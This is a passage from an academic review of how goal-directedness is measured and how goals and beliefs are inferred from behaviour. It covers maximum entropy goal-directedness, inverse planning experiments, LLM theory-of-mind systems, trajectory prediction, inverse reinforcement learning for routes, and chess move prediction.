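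The sum runs over the decisions $D$. $\mathrm{Pa}_D$ is the information that can influence a decision, and $|\mathrm{dom}(D)|$ is the number of options. For each attainable level of expected utility, the set $\Pi_U$ contains the most random policy with that expected utility. Using the most random policy keeps extra assumptions out of the prediction, and including every level covers clumsy agents as well as perfect ones. The formula takes the score of the policy in $\Pi_U$ that best predicts the system and subtracts the score of a uniform guess.

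In the paper's example, a mouse stands in the middle of a corridor with cheese to its left or right, each with probability one half. It moves towards the cheese 80% of the time. Getting the cheese is worth $+1$ and missing it $-1$. The best model policy also goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8. Its average log probability is $0.8 \ln 0.8 + 0.2 \ln 0.2 = -0.50$, compared with $\ln 0.5 = -0.69$ for guessing, and the mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores $\ln 2 = 0.69$, or one bit. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese gets the same score, because the cheese's position predicts its movements just as well.

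MEG measures how much better a goal predicts behaviour than guessing does, without comparing the goal to fixed rules. A mouse that thinks about how to reach the cheese and a mouse with a reflex to turn towards the smell get the same score if they move in the same way. A high score therefore shows that a goal helps predict behaviour, but not that it predicts better than the best fixed rule.

The score also depends on which outcomes the utility function covers. If these include the system's own actions, every deterministic policy can get the maximum score, because the goal may be to act that way. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think it would not be very insightful to measure how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it outputs. The same applies to text written by people. To attribute a goal to the student, an observer has to consider something the email affects, such as whether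 the lecturer moves the deadline, and not just its wording. MacDermott and colleagues add that nobody can compute MEG from observations alone, because computing it requires being able to try other policies in the same environment. A world model trained only on emails would have to predict what other emails would have achieved.

### Missing cheese and other objections

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that measures like this one fail in simple cases. If there is no cheese in the maze, all strategies are equally good at getting it, so wandering looks the same as pursuing cheese. They conclude that any agent would count as directed towards anything outside its influence.

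MacDermott and colleagues already answered this in their 2024 paper by proving that MEG is zero whenever the decisions cannot affect the utility. Rajcic and Søgaard concede in a footnote that the score without cheese is zero, but reply that zero is then also the maximum, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed. That is true but only slightly weakens the answer, since MacDermott and colleagues treat the score as evidence of a goal, and a maze without cheese provides none. The theorem also covers a stone that "craves" cheese but cannot move. In another variant, a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. Rajcic and Søgaard think the answer depends on how one formalises the case. But if all routes have the same utility, the most random policy is the uniform one, and MEG is again zero.

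The score may miss a goal that the agent has no way of achieving. A mouse that searches hard for cheese that isn't there also scores zero for getting cheese, although many people would say that it wants some.

Rajcic and Søgaard's objection about granularity is harder to answer. They ask whether the mouse wants this piece of cheese or any cheese, and whether it would still come if it could only eat the cheese tomorrow. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge in their 2024 paper that the choice of variables and their level of detail affect the score. In one experiment, they widened the target in a small grid from one square to four and computed the best policy each time. Measured against the true goal, MEG fell as the task got easier. When the algorithm could search for a utility function itself, MEG stayed high, because the policy always headed for the nearest target squares and so fitted a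 narrower goal than the true one. This doesn't matter for prediction as long as both goals lead to the same behaviour, but it becomes a problem if someone closes off the nearest squares.

The 2024 paper does not deal with interacting agents. Rajcic and Søgaard put two mice in the maze, each of which smells the cheese and sees what the other decides. Each decision now depends on the other, so the causal graph contains a loop and the usual calculation fails. If one mouse walks away from the cheese, the other has to judge whether it is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Methods from game theory can handle such cases, but the computation they need grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. Modelling the decisions at each time step separately would remove the loop, since a mouse can only react to moves the other has already made, but the mice would still have to guess about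 bluffs. Measuring goals therefore takes much more computation when agents interact, which is a serious limitation for human data, but the objection doesn't show that there are no goals to measure.

### Measurements on language models

A mouse may fail to reach the cheese because it doesn't care, because it isn't able to, or because it is mistaken about where the cheese is. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the first two explanations with a ratio:

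$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{\text{actual performance} - \text{random performance}}{\text{performance at full use of capabilities} - \text{random performance}}$$

They estimated capabilities from subtasks. In one task, a model had to build the highest possible tower from two blocks, using a measuring tool that had random errors but could be used repeatedly. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built a poor arrangement. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness, and the models' ranking was roughly the same across tasks. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only somewhat. Newer models have since replaced these, so the scores are out of date, but the method still applies.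 Rajcic and Søgaard grant that the method could in theory deal with the stone and the black hole.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites Rajcic and Søgaard's criticism as a reason to look at what a system takes to be true. Arghal and colleagues tested whether GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, could reach a goal square in grids of up to 15 by 15 cells. Rotating or mirroring a grid did not significantly change the model's performance, which suggests that it wasn't relying on quirks of the layout. But when the grid contained a useless key, the model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model learned to associate keys with progress in games during training. If so, the best account of this model combines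 a goal with something closer to a fixed rule.

They then trained a small network to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity. Of the moves that were wrong in the real grid, 58% on average were right in the reconstructed one, which would mean that many errors came from false beliefs about the grid. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the real grid accounted for more of the model's moves overall than the reconstruction did, about 87% against 82.5%. The reconstruction accounted for more moves only when several positions for the model and the goal could count as correct, which also makes any move more likely to fit. Changing the internal activity at a single layer also had no effect on the moves, so it is unclear whether the model uses the information that the researchers read out.

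### Relative to an observer

Rajcic and Søgaard mainly conclude that no measure of goal-directedness is objective, because each one measures how well a modelling framework fits a system. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, reach a similar view with a different argument. They consider four conditions for agency: a boundary around the system, actions that originate inside it, a goal, and behaviour that adapts to inputs. Whether a system meets each condition depends on a choice the observer has already made. Even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20°C has a goal if "set the temperature to 20°C" counts as one. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that agency could then no longer be an objective feature of a system. That is an unwelcome consequence of the view, but it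 doesn't show that the view is false.

The consequence may also be milder than it sounds, because the probability of an agent follows from the data once an observer has fixed the possible goals, the rival rules, the prior and the penalty for computation. Similarly, a car's speed depends on whether one measures it from the pavement or from another car, but it is a matter of fact once that choice is made. The observer's choices can still matter, as in the grid experiments, where one assumption about changes of mind reversed a conclusion.

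Two world models that learn from the same emails, but with different priors or computing budgets, could therefore explain the same sentence differently, one by a goal and the other by a habit. Their explanations are most likely to match when one kind is far shorter than the other, as when a student adapts a request to each lecturer's rules. They are most likely to differ for stock phrases that people write without much thought.

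## How can goals and beliefs be inferred from behaviour?

Nobody observes a goal, so an observer has to work it out from what the agent does. Inverse planning does this with Bayes' rule, using a planner to supply the likelihood:

$$P(\text{goal}, \text{belief} \mid \text{actions}) \propto P(\text{actions} \mid \text{goal}, \text{belief}) \times P(\text{goal}, \text{belief})$$

For each possible pair of goal and belief, the planner computes how someone who held them would act. A pair becomes more probable if it leads to the actions the observer saw. The prior might reflect, for instance, that more commuters are heading for the station than for the cemetery.

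### From values to probabilities

Inverse planning also has to allow for mistakes, so most versions make better actions more likely without making them certain:

$$P(a \mid s, g) = \frac{e^{\beta Q_g(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q_g(s,a')}}$$

$Q_g(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in situation $s$ for an agent with goal $g$. This value is the agent's expected gain from then on, minus penalties for things such as the distance it still has to travel. The number $\beta$ sets how reliably the agent picks the best action. At $\beta = 0$ the agent chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows it approaches always choosing the best action.

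Suppose an agent can step left or right. A step left is worth 2 units more than a step right if its goal is A, and 2 units less if its goal is B. With $\beta = 1$, an agent heading for A steps left with probability $e^2/(e^2+1) = 0.88$, and an agent heading for B does so with probability 0.12. If both goals were equally likely initially, one step left raises the probability of A to 0.88. A second step left raises it to 0.98, because each step left multiplies the odds of A by $e^2$, or about 7.4. A step right would cancel one of the steps left. With $\beta = 0.5$, it takes two steps left to reach 0.88, because the steps of a less reliable agent are weaker evidence of its goal.

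Here, agents make large mistakes less often than small ones, whereas Orseau and colleagues' test for agents treated all mistakes as equally likely. With two options and $\beta = 1$, an agent takes an option that is worse by 2 units 12% of the time, but one that is worse by 5 units only 0.7% of the time. The observer also has to assume or estimate $\beta$, and can't always tell from behaviour alone whether an agent has an unusual goal or plans poorly.

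### Aliens in a maze

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, tested whether people's judgements about goals follow this calculation. They showed 16 people animations of a dot moving through a 17-by-9 grid, and described the dot as an intelligent alien. The grid contained three possible goals and a wall that sometimes had a gap. Each of the 99 animations paused partway, and the participants rated how likely each goal was. In a second experiment, 16 people saw longer paths and rated which goal the alien had in mind at an earlier point. In a third, 23 people watched an alien reach the same place up to four times, then judged which of two routes it would take from a new starting point.

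Three of the models used a planner that tends to choose short routes, and differed in the goals they allowed: a single fixed goal, a goal that may change after any step, or a goal with a possible stop on the way. The alternative was a simple rule that the alien's goal is probably whatever it has just moved towards. The table gives the correlation between each model's predictions and people's average ratings.

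| Model | Current goal | Earlier goal | Route from a new start |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Goal may change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Goal with a possible stop | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Latest move only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The simple rule did almost as well as the best planner in the first experiment, since an alien heading for A has usually just moved towards A. Their ratings differed when the alien walked around the wall even though there was a gap. The gap was a shorter way to B, so an alien that wanted B would have gone through it. A few steps later, the alien's latest moves fitted A and B equally well, but people still rated A nearly twice as likely as B, and so did the planners. The simple rule rated the two goals about equal.

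The third experiment distinguished the models much more clearly. If an alien repeatedly made a detour through one square, people expected it to visit that square from a new starting point as well. This expectation was stronger when the detour was longer and when the alien came from several directions. The model with changing goals treated each detour as an arbitrary change of goal, so it predicted more arbitrary changes in future.

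No model performed best in all three experiments, so the results support inverse planning more strongly than they support any particular account of what goals people consider. The best-fitting value of $\beta$ also varied, from 0.5 to 5. Because Baker and colleagues told the participants that the dots were intelligent aliens, the experiments did not test how people decide that something is an agent.

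### What a detour reveals about beliefs

The planner in these models knows the whole maze. To include agents who see only part of their surroundings, researchers use a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. In a POMDP, the agent holds a probability for each possible state of the world, revises these probabilities when it sees something new, and chooses actions that have high expected value given its current beliefs. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, invert this process. For a single action $A$, with $V$ standing for what the agent sees, their rule is

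$$P(B, D, V, S \mid A) \propto P(A \mid B_1, D)\; P(B_1 \mid V, B_0)\; P(V \mid S)\; P(B_0, D, S).$$

The last factor is the prior over the agent's initial beliefs $B_0$, its desires $D$ and the situation $S$. The situation determines what the agent can see. The agent updates $B_0$ to $B_1$ based on what it sees, then acts on $B_1$ and $D$. The $B$ on the left stands for both $B_0$ and $B_1$.

In one example, a hungry student leaves an office on a campus with two parking spots for food trucks. The student can see a Korean truck in the near spot, but walks past it and around a building to look at the far spot, where a Lebanese truck is parked. The student then goes back to the Korean truck. People who watched this judged that the student wanted Mexican food most and had believed that the Mexican truck was in the far spot. No Mexican truck appears in the scene, so an observer who considered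 only visible goals could not reach this conclusion.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the student's favourite could be any of the three trucks, and that the student is sure of one of three things about the far spot: it holds the Lebanese truck, it holds the Mexican truck, or it is empty. Each of the nine combinations has a prior of 11%. The student walks around the building with probability 0.9 if sure of finding the favourite there, and 0.1 otherwise. After the walk, there is a 36% chance that the student wants and expects Lebanese food, and the same chance that the student wants and expects Mexican food. On seeing the Lebanese truck, the student turns back with probability 0.1 if it is the favourite, and 0.9 if not. After the student turns back, the Mexican combination has a probability of 59% and the Lebanese one 7%. The most likely explanation is now that the student wants Mexican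 food and wrongly expected to find it. The observer could not have inferred either the desire or the false belief without considering the other.

Baker and colleagues collected ratings from 16 people on 73 scenarios of this kind. They also ran an online experiment in which 176 participants saw where a person walked and had to infer the positions of three food carts that were hidden from them. The participants knew which carts the person preferred, and that the person's two favourites might be closed. If the person looked at the north spot, then the west one, and then returned north, participants concluded that the second-favourite cart was in the north and the favourite was in the west but closed.

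The researchers tested the full model, two versions that each had a part removed, and a heuristic that mapped motion directly onto ratings without representing mental states. They calculated the correlations on scenarios they had left out when fitting the models.

| Model | Desires | Initial beliefs | Positions of carts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Agent always knows the true state | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
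| Walking costs the agent nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Motion heuristic | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

The motion heuristic predicted people's ratings of beliefs as well as the full model did, so a planner would have added little to predicting those ratings alone. But the heuristic had ten weights fitted to the ratings, and its predictions mostly fell into two clusters, so it missed finer differences. It did worse than the full model on desires, and also on the carts, even with 48 new weights fitted for that experiment.

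The correlation of 0.91 for desires is weaker evidence than it seems, because the 73 scenarios fall into only seven types, such as going straight to the near truck or checking the far spot and coming back. Within a type, the model's predictions had no detectable relation to people's ratings of desires, so the comparison was closer to a test on seven cases than on 73.

The experiment with the carts matters more for world models. When people explain what someone does, they also learn about things that only that person has seen. A model of human text could learn in the same way, because writers respond to many facts that they never state.

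All these correlations measure agreement with observers, not whether the observers are right. The hungry students, for example, were animations, so they had no real desires against which to check the observers' judgments. Baker and colleagues point out that people may expect others to plan better than they actually do. If so, inverse planning would describe how people think about minds more accurately than it describes how minds work.

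### Where the hypotheses come from

In these experiments, the researchers wrote out every possible goal, belief and action by hand, which nobody can do for human text. Several newer systems use a language model to supply some of these pieces, and most of them use Bayes' rule for the inference itself.

*Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model only to translate sentences such as "The player believes that there is a red key in box 1" into formal logic. An inverse planner then works out how probable they are from the player's actions. In the experiment, a hundred people watched a player collect keys from closed boxes to unlock doors and reach a gem, in 18 puzzles, and rated the player's likely goals and beliefs. If a player who needed a blue key walked past box 1, people doubted that the player believed there was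 one inside. The full model's estimates had a correlation with people's ratings of 0.93 for goals and 0.92 for beliefs. The correlations were only 0.17 and 0.04 for a simpler model, which assumed that players always move physically closer to their goal, because fetching a key often means walking away from the gem. The players knew where every key was, so the experiment didn't involve false beliefs.

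Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025), in *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, gave the language model a larger role, using it to propose 20 hypotheses about a diner's preferences and estimate how likely each action was under each hypothesis. In the main test, the diner passed a Chinese restaurant, found a Japanese one closed, and went back to the Chinese one. The hypothesis that best fits this behaviour is that the diner prefers Japanese food, then Chinese, then Mexican. The hybrid of GPT-4o and inverse planning gave this hypothesis a probability of 48.4%. GPT-4o alone gave it 11.9% when asked to reason step by step and 1.2% when asked to answer directly. Much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4o, so the size of this gap is weak evidence about current ones.

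*Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that writes a new agent model for each situation. Gemini 2.0 Flash reads the instructions and pictures that the human participants saw, and writes a small program describing the surroundings, the possible actions, and what the agent might want or believe. A separate program then uses exact inference to work backwards from the agent's actions to its likely goals and beliefs. The tests included 78 scenes with food trucks and puzzles whose written rules changed what a key could open, for instance by limiting it to doors of a different colour. The system matched human judgements better than OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o did in every domain. When Gemini wrote the same agent model but also estimated the answers itself, the results were significantly worse, which suggests that much of the benefit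 came from the exact inference. The system did have help from a tutorial and a worked example in its prompt.

A language model can also replace the planner in estimating which actions a goal makes likely. Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2025) did this with models of up to 405 billion parameters in *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning*. Their system correctly answered 81.3% of questions about people searching for household objects, compared with 93.0% for humans. In separate tests of planning, the smaller models became less accurate as tasks required more steps, while the largest one stayed accurate. A language model that replaces the planner therefore still has to handle the difficulty of planning.

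### Sharing a burrito

Physical effort is not the only thing that makes an action costly. Two colleagues might happily walk across a campus for lunch but feel uncomfortable eating from the same burrito. Chen, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships*, add this discomfort to the cost of an action:

$$\text{cost} = \text{effort} + \text{risk} \times (1 - I)^k$$

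Here, risk is how much the action exposes two people to each other, and $I$ is the intimacy of their relationship, from 0 to 1. The exponent $k$ sets how quickly intimacy reduces discomfort. If biting from the same burrito has a risk of 4 and $k$ is 1, the discomfort is 3.6 for near-strangers with an intimacy of 0.1, and 0.4 for a couple with an intimacy of 0.9.

The model treats the pair as a single planner, and a language model lists what else they could have done. In six preregistered experiments with 1,554 people, participants read about pairs who walked away from something, went to some trouble to share it at a distance, or shared it closely. Sharing a burrito bite by bite made participants think the pair were close. The effect was weaker if the pair were very hungry or the nearest knife was far away, because hunger or inconvenience could also explain the choice. A model that simply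 linked close contact with intimacy predicted the direction of these judgements but not how they depended on hunger and effort. A standard inverse planner, without the discomfort term, couldn't infer the relationship at all.

The full model's correlations with human judgements were about 0.99, partly because Chen and colleagues averaged the ratings over 16 stories before comparing them, which removes most of the variation between stories. The reported results also include an unplanned adjustment to the model. The model's predictions about other situations, such as sharing a bed or confiding in someone, are stronger evidence. They used weights fitted only to stories about food, and their correlation with human judgements was still 0.977.

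### Learning to infer minds from examples

A system could learn to recognise goals and beliefs from examples instead of running a planner in reverse each time. In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network on 2,040 trips by 15 simulated pedestrians. The pedestrians could visit 24 places in six categories, such as food and classes, and sometimes wrongly believed that a place was closed. The network estimated each pedestrian's desires and beliefs from earlier trips, then combined these estimates with the current path to predict the destination.

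Halfway through a trip, the network predicted the right destination 36.3% of the time, compared with 34.8% for an inverse planner. By the end, the planner was right 93.1% of the time and the network 55.6%. The comparison favours the planner because its assumptions about routes closely matched how the simulator produced them. The network also averages over all the steps of a path, which dilutes the information in the last one.

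Because the network has separate variables for desires and beliefs, researchers can edit them. Replacing a pedestrian's desires with an interest in only one category, such as food, raised the predicted probability of that category by 34 percentage points on average. Marking the actual destination as closed in the pedestrian's beliefs made the network less likely to predict it. The network learned these variables partly from labels of each pedestrian's beliefs and desires, which Doering and colleagues could get from the simulator but which don't exist for real people.

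The network was also poor at identifying false beliefs. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its detections that were correct with the share of false beliefs it found, was 33.3%. Removing beliefs from the network changed its predictions of destinations by less than one percentage point, while removing desires made them much worse. This simulation therefore put strong pressure on the network to represent desires and almost none to represent beliefs. Pedestrians believed that at most five of the 24 places were closed, so false beliefs probably changed few destinations. This fits the result about causal states that an optimal predictor has to keep information about a belief only as far as the belief affects what happens next.

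### The cost of inference and the appeal of cheap cues

Inverse planning takes a lot of computation because each combination of goal and belief needs its own plan. In the town with 100 junctions and ten roads that might be closed, an observer would have to consider 100 destinations and 1,024 combinations of beliefs, or 102,400 plans for each commuter. Commuters who are unsure about a road add many more. In their 2017 paper, Baker and colleagues acknowledge that finding the best plan in a POMDP is intractable in general, although approximate methods can handle some problems with millions of states. They also say that their model describes which conclusions people reach, not how they reach them. An observer might reduce the computation by guessing someone's beliefs, inferring their desires from that guess, and then using the desires to correct the guess. Chen and colleagues suggest reducing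 it by comparing an action with only a few relevant alternatives.

People seem to consider the cost of watching others when they learn from them. Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind*, recruited 222 people for a treasure hunt in which they could search for themselves or pay a small cost to watch a player who knew where everything was. On one map, participants watched for 2.86 steps on average before the other player's turn revealed the location they needed. When the researchers added two more possible locations, participants watched for 7.0 steps. They also stopped early once they could tell that the other player wanted a different treasure. The best model predicted how long people watched with a correlation of 0.83, while models that didn't infer the other player's goal fitted poorly. These results don't show that people also try to limit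 how much they think. The best model uses more computation to reduce watching, since it simulates what the other player will do next.

The objection that people use simpler cues is partly right. Relying on the latest move worked nearly as well as using a planner for most paths in the maze, and the motion heuristic did as well as the full model on beliefs about food trucks. Simple cues failed when the agent had to move away from its goal to reach it, when a route it had not taken was informative, and when observers had to predict its behaviour from a new starting point. More sophisticated learned cues might do better than the simple ones researchers have tested. Baker and colleagues suggest in their 2017 paper that neural networks could learn to make fast approximate inferences in routine cases.

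Even if people mostly rely on cues, they use many of those cues to infer what someone wants. The latest-move rule, for example, still identifies a goal, but does so with little computation. A world model could also use cues to recognise a familiar goal quickly, and then use a planner to work out what someone with that goal will do when circumstances change.

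## Do models with goals predict people better than models without them?

Most of the inverse planning experiments measured how well a model agrees with human observers. A stricter test is to predict what people do next and compare the model's accuracy with that of a model that has no variable for a goal. Studies of walking, driving, chess and choices in laboratory experiments include comparisons close to this. Few researchers designed these comparisons to test whether goals matter, so the models often differ in other ways too.

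### Walking

Researchers usually test walking predictions on the ETH and UCY recordings, which show 1,950 pedestrians in five public places. A model receives 3.2 seconds of someone's movements and predicts the next 4.8 seconds. Its error is the distance between the predicted and actual positions, averaged over those 4.8 seconds or measured at the end.

Schöller, Aravantinos and colleagues (2019), in *What the Constant Velocity Model Can Teach Us About Pedestrian Motion Prediction*, compared neural networks with a simple rule that repeats the person's last step. The rule's average error was 0.39 m, while the two best networks had errors of 0.44 m and 0.45 m. The networks did worse partly because they had learned the layout of the places they were trained on. At one of the five locations, outside a hotel, most people walk up or down the picture, while at the other four most walk across it.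 A simple network trained on those four had an error of 1.59 m at the hotel, compared with 0.27 m for the rule.

Later models, such as PECNet from *It Is Not the Journey but the Destination* (2020), first predict where the person will be at the end and then fill in the path. PECNet's error in predicting a single future position grew until about the seventh of the 12 time steps, then levelled off and fell slightly. This is what one would expect if people head for a place but vary their route. Giving PECNet the true endpoint reduced its average error only from 9.96 to 8.24 pixels on the Stanford Drone recordings of a university campus.

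A position 4.8 seconds away is also seldom a person's actual goal, since most people will only be halfway across a square by then. *From Goals, Waypoints & Paths To Long Term Human Trajectory Forecasting* (Mangalam, An and colleagues, 2020) therefore extends the prediction to 30 seconds. Its model, Y-net, predicts an endpoint and a halfway point, and uses a map of pavements, roads and buildings. Social GAN, a 2018 network, predicts the path without first predicting an endpoint. Each model makes 20 predictions, and only the most accurate one is scored.

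| Recordings and horizon | Social GAN: average / final error (pixels) | PECNet | Y-net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Drone, 4.8 seconds | 27.2 / 41.4 | 10.0 / 15.9 | 7.9 / 11.9 |
| Stanford Drone, 30 seconds | 155.3 / 307.9 | 72.2 / 118.1 | 47.9 / 66.7 |
| Road intersections, 30 seconds | 38.6 / 84.6 | 20.3 / 33.0 | 15.0 / 21.1 |

These results support goals over long horizons less strongly than they seem to. Social GAN and PECNet both work without a picture of the scene, but only PECNet predicts the endpoint. On the campus, Social GAN's final error was 2.6 times PECNet's at both 4.8 and 30 seconds, so predicting the endpoint helped no more, in proportion, over the longer horizon. Y-net's lead over PECNet did grow as the horizon went from 5 to 60 seconds, but both models predict endpoints, so the likelier cause is what Y-net adds, such as the map. Social GAN is also a weak baseline. In Schöller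 and colleagues' tests, it was less accurate than a constant-velocity rule once they added random turns so that the rule could also make 20 guesses.

*Pedestrian Motion Model Using Non-Parametric Trajectory Clustering and Discrete Transition Points* (2020) reports a larger advantage for a model that predicts people's final locations. Its predictions included the correct location 95% of the time, compared with 39% for constant velocity. This measure favours a model that can predict several locations over a rule that extends a single line.

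In predictions over 4.8 seconds, models without an explicit endpoint have caught up with those that have one. *AGMA* (2026) reports an average error of 0.18 m and a final error of 0.29 m on ETH and UCY, the best in its comparison. That comparison leaves out Y-net, which had reported 0.18 m and 0.27 m in 2020. *DD-MDN* (Hetzel, Turacan and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.19 m and 0.31 m, also without predefined endpoints, and says that progress on these recordings has stalled since 2023. At road intersections, its model had an average error of 0.20 m, compared with 0.55 m for Y-net. Models that predict goals are still competitive on the campus recordings, where *TSCA-Net* (2026) improves on Y-net. Small differences between papers mean little, though. A constant-velocity model with 20 guesses has an average error of 0.28 m according to Schöller and colleagues, but 0.47 m on the same recordings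 according to *TrajEvo* (2025).

*VISTA* (2025) reports a more direct test, though probably not a fair one. Removing the predicted goal from its model raised the average error of the best guess on the campus from 7.85 to 25.79 pixels. But the full model makes 20 guesses by trying 20 goals, so without goals it could probably make only one. Averaged over all 20 guesses, the full model's error was 28.4 pixels, no better than the version without goals. Comparing this average across models gives fairer evidence that endpoints help. VISTA and Y-net had errors of 28 and 32 pixels, while two rival models without endpoints both had errors of about 38. The best of the 20 guesses was about equally good in all four models.

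AGMA also shows why it is hard to call a model goal-free. It groups complete walks by similarity, condenses the groups into 1,000 patterns, and gives more weight to the patterns that fit a person's first few steps. Like the library of tables in the commuter town, these patterns can largely take the place of destinations.

### Driving routes

Inverse planning infers a destination when the costs of travelling are known. Inverse reinforcement learning, in its usual form for route data, works the other way round and infers the costs from trips with known destinations. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied it to GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, who had covered over 100,000 miles. They described each route by 22 features, such as the miles driven on each type of road and the number of left turns, and set its probability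 to

$$P(\text{route}) = \frac{e^{\theta \cdot f(\text{route})}}{Z}.$$

Here $f$ lists the features, $\theta$ contains the weights to be learned, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. This is the most random distribution that reproduces the drivers' average features, so it adds no preferences beyond those needed to match these averages.

The formula assigns probabilities to whole routes, while the usual rule in inverse planning assigns them to one action at a time, which can change the prediction. Suppose three equally good routes lead to a destination, and two of them start on the same road. A planner that chooses one turn at a time gives the route that starts on a different road a probability of 50% and the other two 25% each. Ziebart and colleagues' model gives each route a probability of one third.

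They trained the models on about 1,850 trips and tested them on 7,403 others.

| Model | Share of the route predicted correctly | Trips at least 90% correct |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| One turn at a time | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| Whole routes (maximum entropy) | 78.8% | 53.0% |

Every model in the table was given the destination, including the one that predicted the fastest route. The results therefore show that a better account of what drivers want improves predictions, but not that models with goals predict better than models without them. In practice, an observer may also have to infer the destination. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) did this in *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, using the part of the route already driven.

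*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) applied the approach to a road network with 200 million states and 110 million training routes. Worldwide, the learned costs predicted 49.6% of car trips exactly, compared with 42.8% for hand-tuned costs and 38.9% for the fastest route. The paper's reason for learning costs is that a table of turns would need separate entries for every destination, which also favoured a planner in the commuter town. For this reason, nobody trained such a table for comparison.

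Much of the improvement came from memorising particular roads. In nine test cities, a version that used only general features, such as speed limits and road types, predicted 45.5% of car trips exactly. A version with a separate learned value for each road predicted 49.3%, and one that combined these values with a neural network predicted 50.3%. One of the values corrected a mistake in Nottingham, where the map had marked a popular route as private because of a gate that never closes. Models trained in one region also predicted trips less well in other regions.

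### Chess

Nearly all chess players want to win, but a program with that goal and a good planner doesn't necessarily predict their moves well, even if it plays better than any person. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues, 2020) compared programs' predictions on games from the website Lichess. Stockfish picked the player's actual move at most about 41% of the time, and versions of Leela, which is based on a neural network, reached about 46%. Maia, the network introduced in the paper, reached about 52%. It was trained only to imitate players of a given strength, and it chose moves without searching ahead.

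This counts against a perfect planner more than against a goal, since people who want to win still overlook things. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, put the two approaches together. Their program searches ahead for good moves but pays a penalty for departing from what an imitation network expects. With one common form of penalty, the probability of a move $a$ becomes

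$$\pi(a) \propto \tau(a)\, e^{Q(a)/\lambda},$$

where $\tau(a)$ is the imitation network's probability, $Q(a)$ is the value that the search finds, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. In an example with invented numbers, the network gives one move 60%, a second 30% and a third 10%. If the search rates the second move higher than the other two by exactly $\lambda$, its probability rises to 54%, and the first move's falls to 40%.

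In chess and Go, an imitation network combined with a goal-directed planner predicted human moves better than the network alone, and also played better. Adding a goal therefore improved predictions even for a network already trained on a very large number of human games, but only when the planner stayed close to human habits. In a version of the board game Diplomacy without messages between players, the combination predicted moves about as well as imitation alone and played much better.

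A network that doesn't search may also have learned to look ahead internally. Jenner and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, found that Leela's network represents good future moves and that its choice of the next move sometimes depends on them. Leela learned by playing against itself, so this doesn't show that Maia also looks ahead.

### Choices in experiments

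Economists have long explained risky choices in terms of desires and beliefs. In expected utility theory, people multiply how much they value each outcome by its probability, add up the results, and choose the gamble with the highest total. Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021), in *Using Large-Scale Experiments and Machine Learning to Discover Theories of Human Decision-Making*, collected people's choices in nearly 10,000 problems, each offering two gambles. They trained neural networks to predict the choices, varying how tightly theory constrained each network. Some could learn only how people value money, others could also learn how people distort probabilities, and the most flexible could use any feature of the two gambles.

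The theories helped when there was little data, and the flexible networks predicted best when there was plenty. Peterson and colleagues then found a compact model that predicted about as well as the flexible networks. It mixes several ways of valuing money and weighting probabilities, and the mix depends on the problem. The predictions thus improved because the model allowed more freedom in how people evaluate the gambles, and it can still be read as an account of values and beliefs.

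Flexible models needn't be large to predict behavior well. Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025), in *Discovering Cognitive Strategies with Tiny Recurrent Neural Networks*, studied six tasks in which animals or people learn from rewards. Networks with only one to four units often predicted an individual's choices better than standard psychological models, and as well as larger networks. A goal variable would add little to predictions in these tasks, because every subject is after the same reward. Their choices vary with what they have learned so far about where to find it, and a few units can keep track of that.

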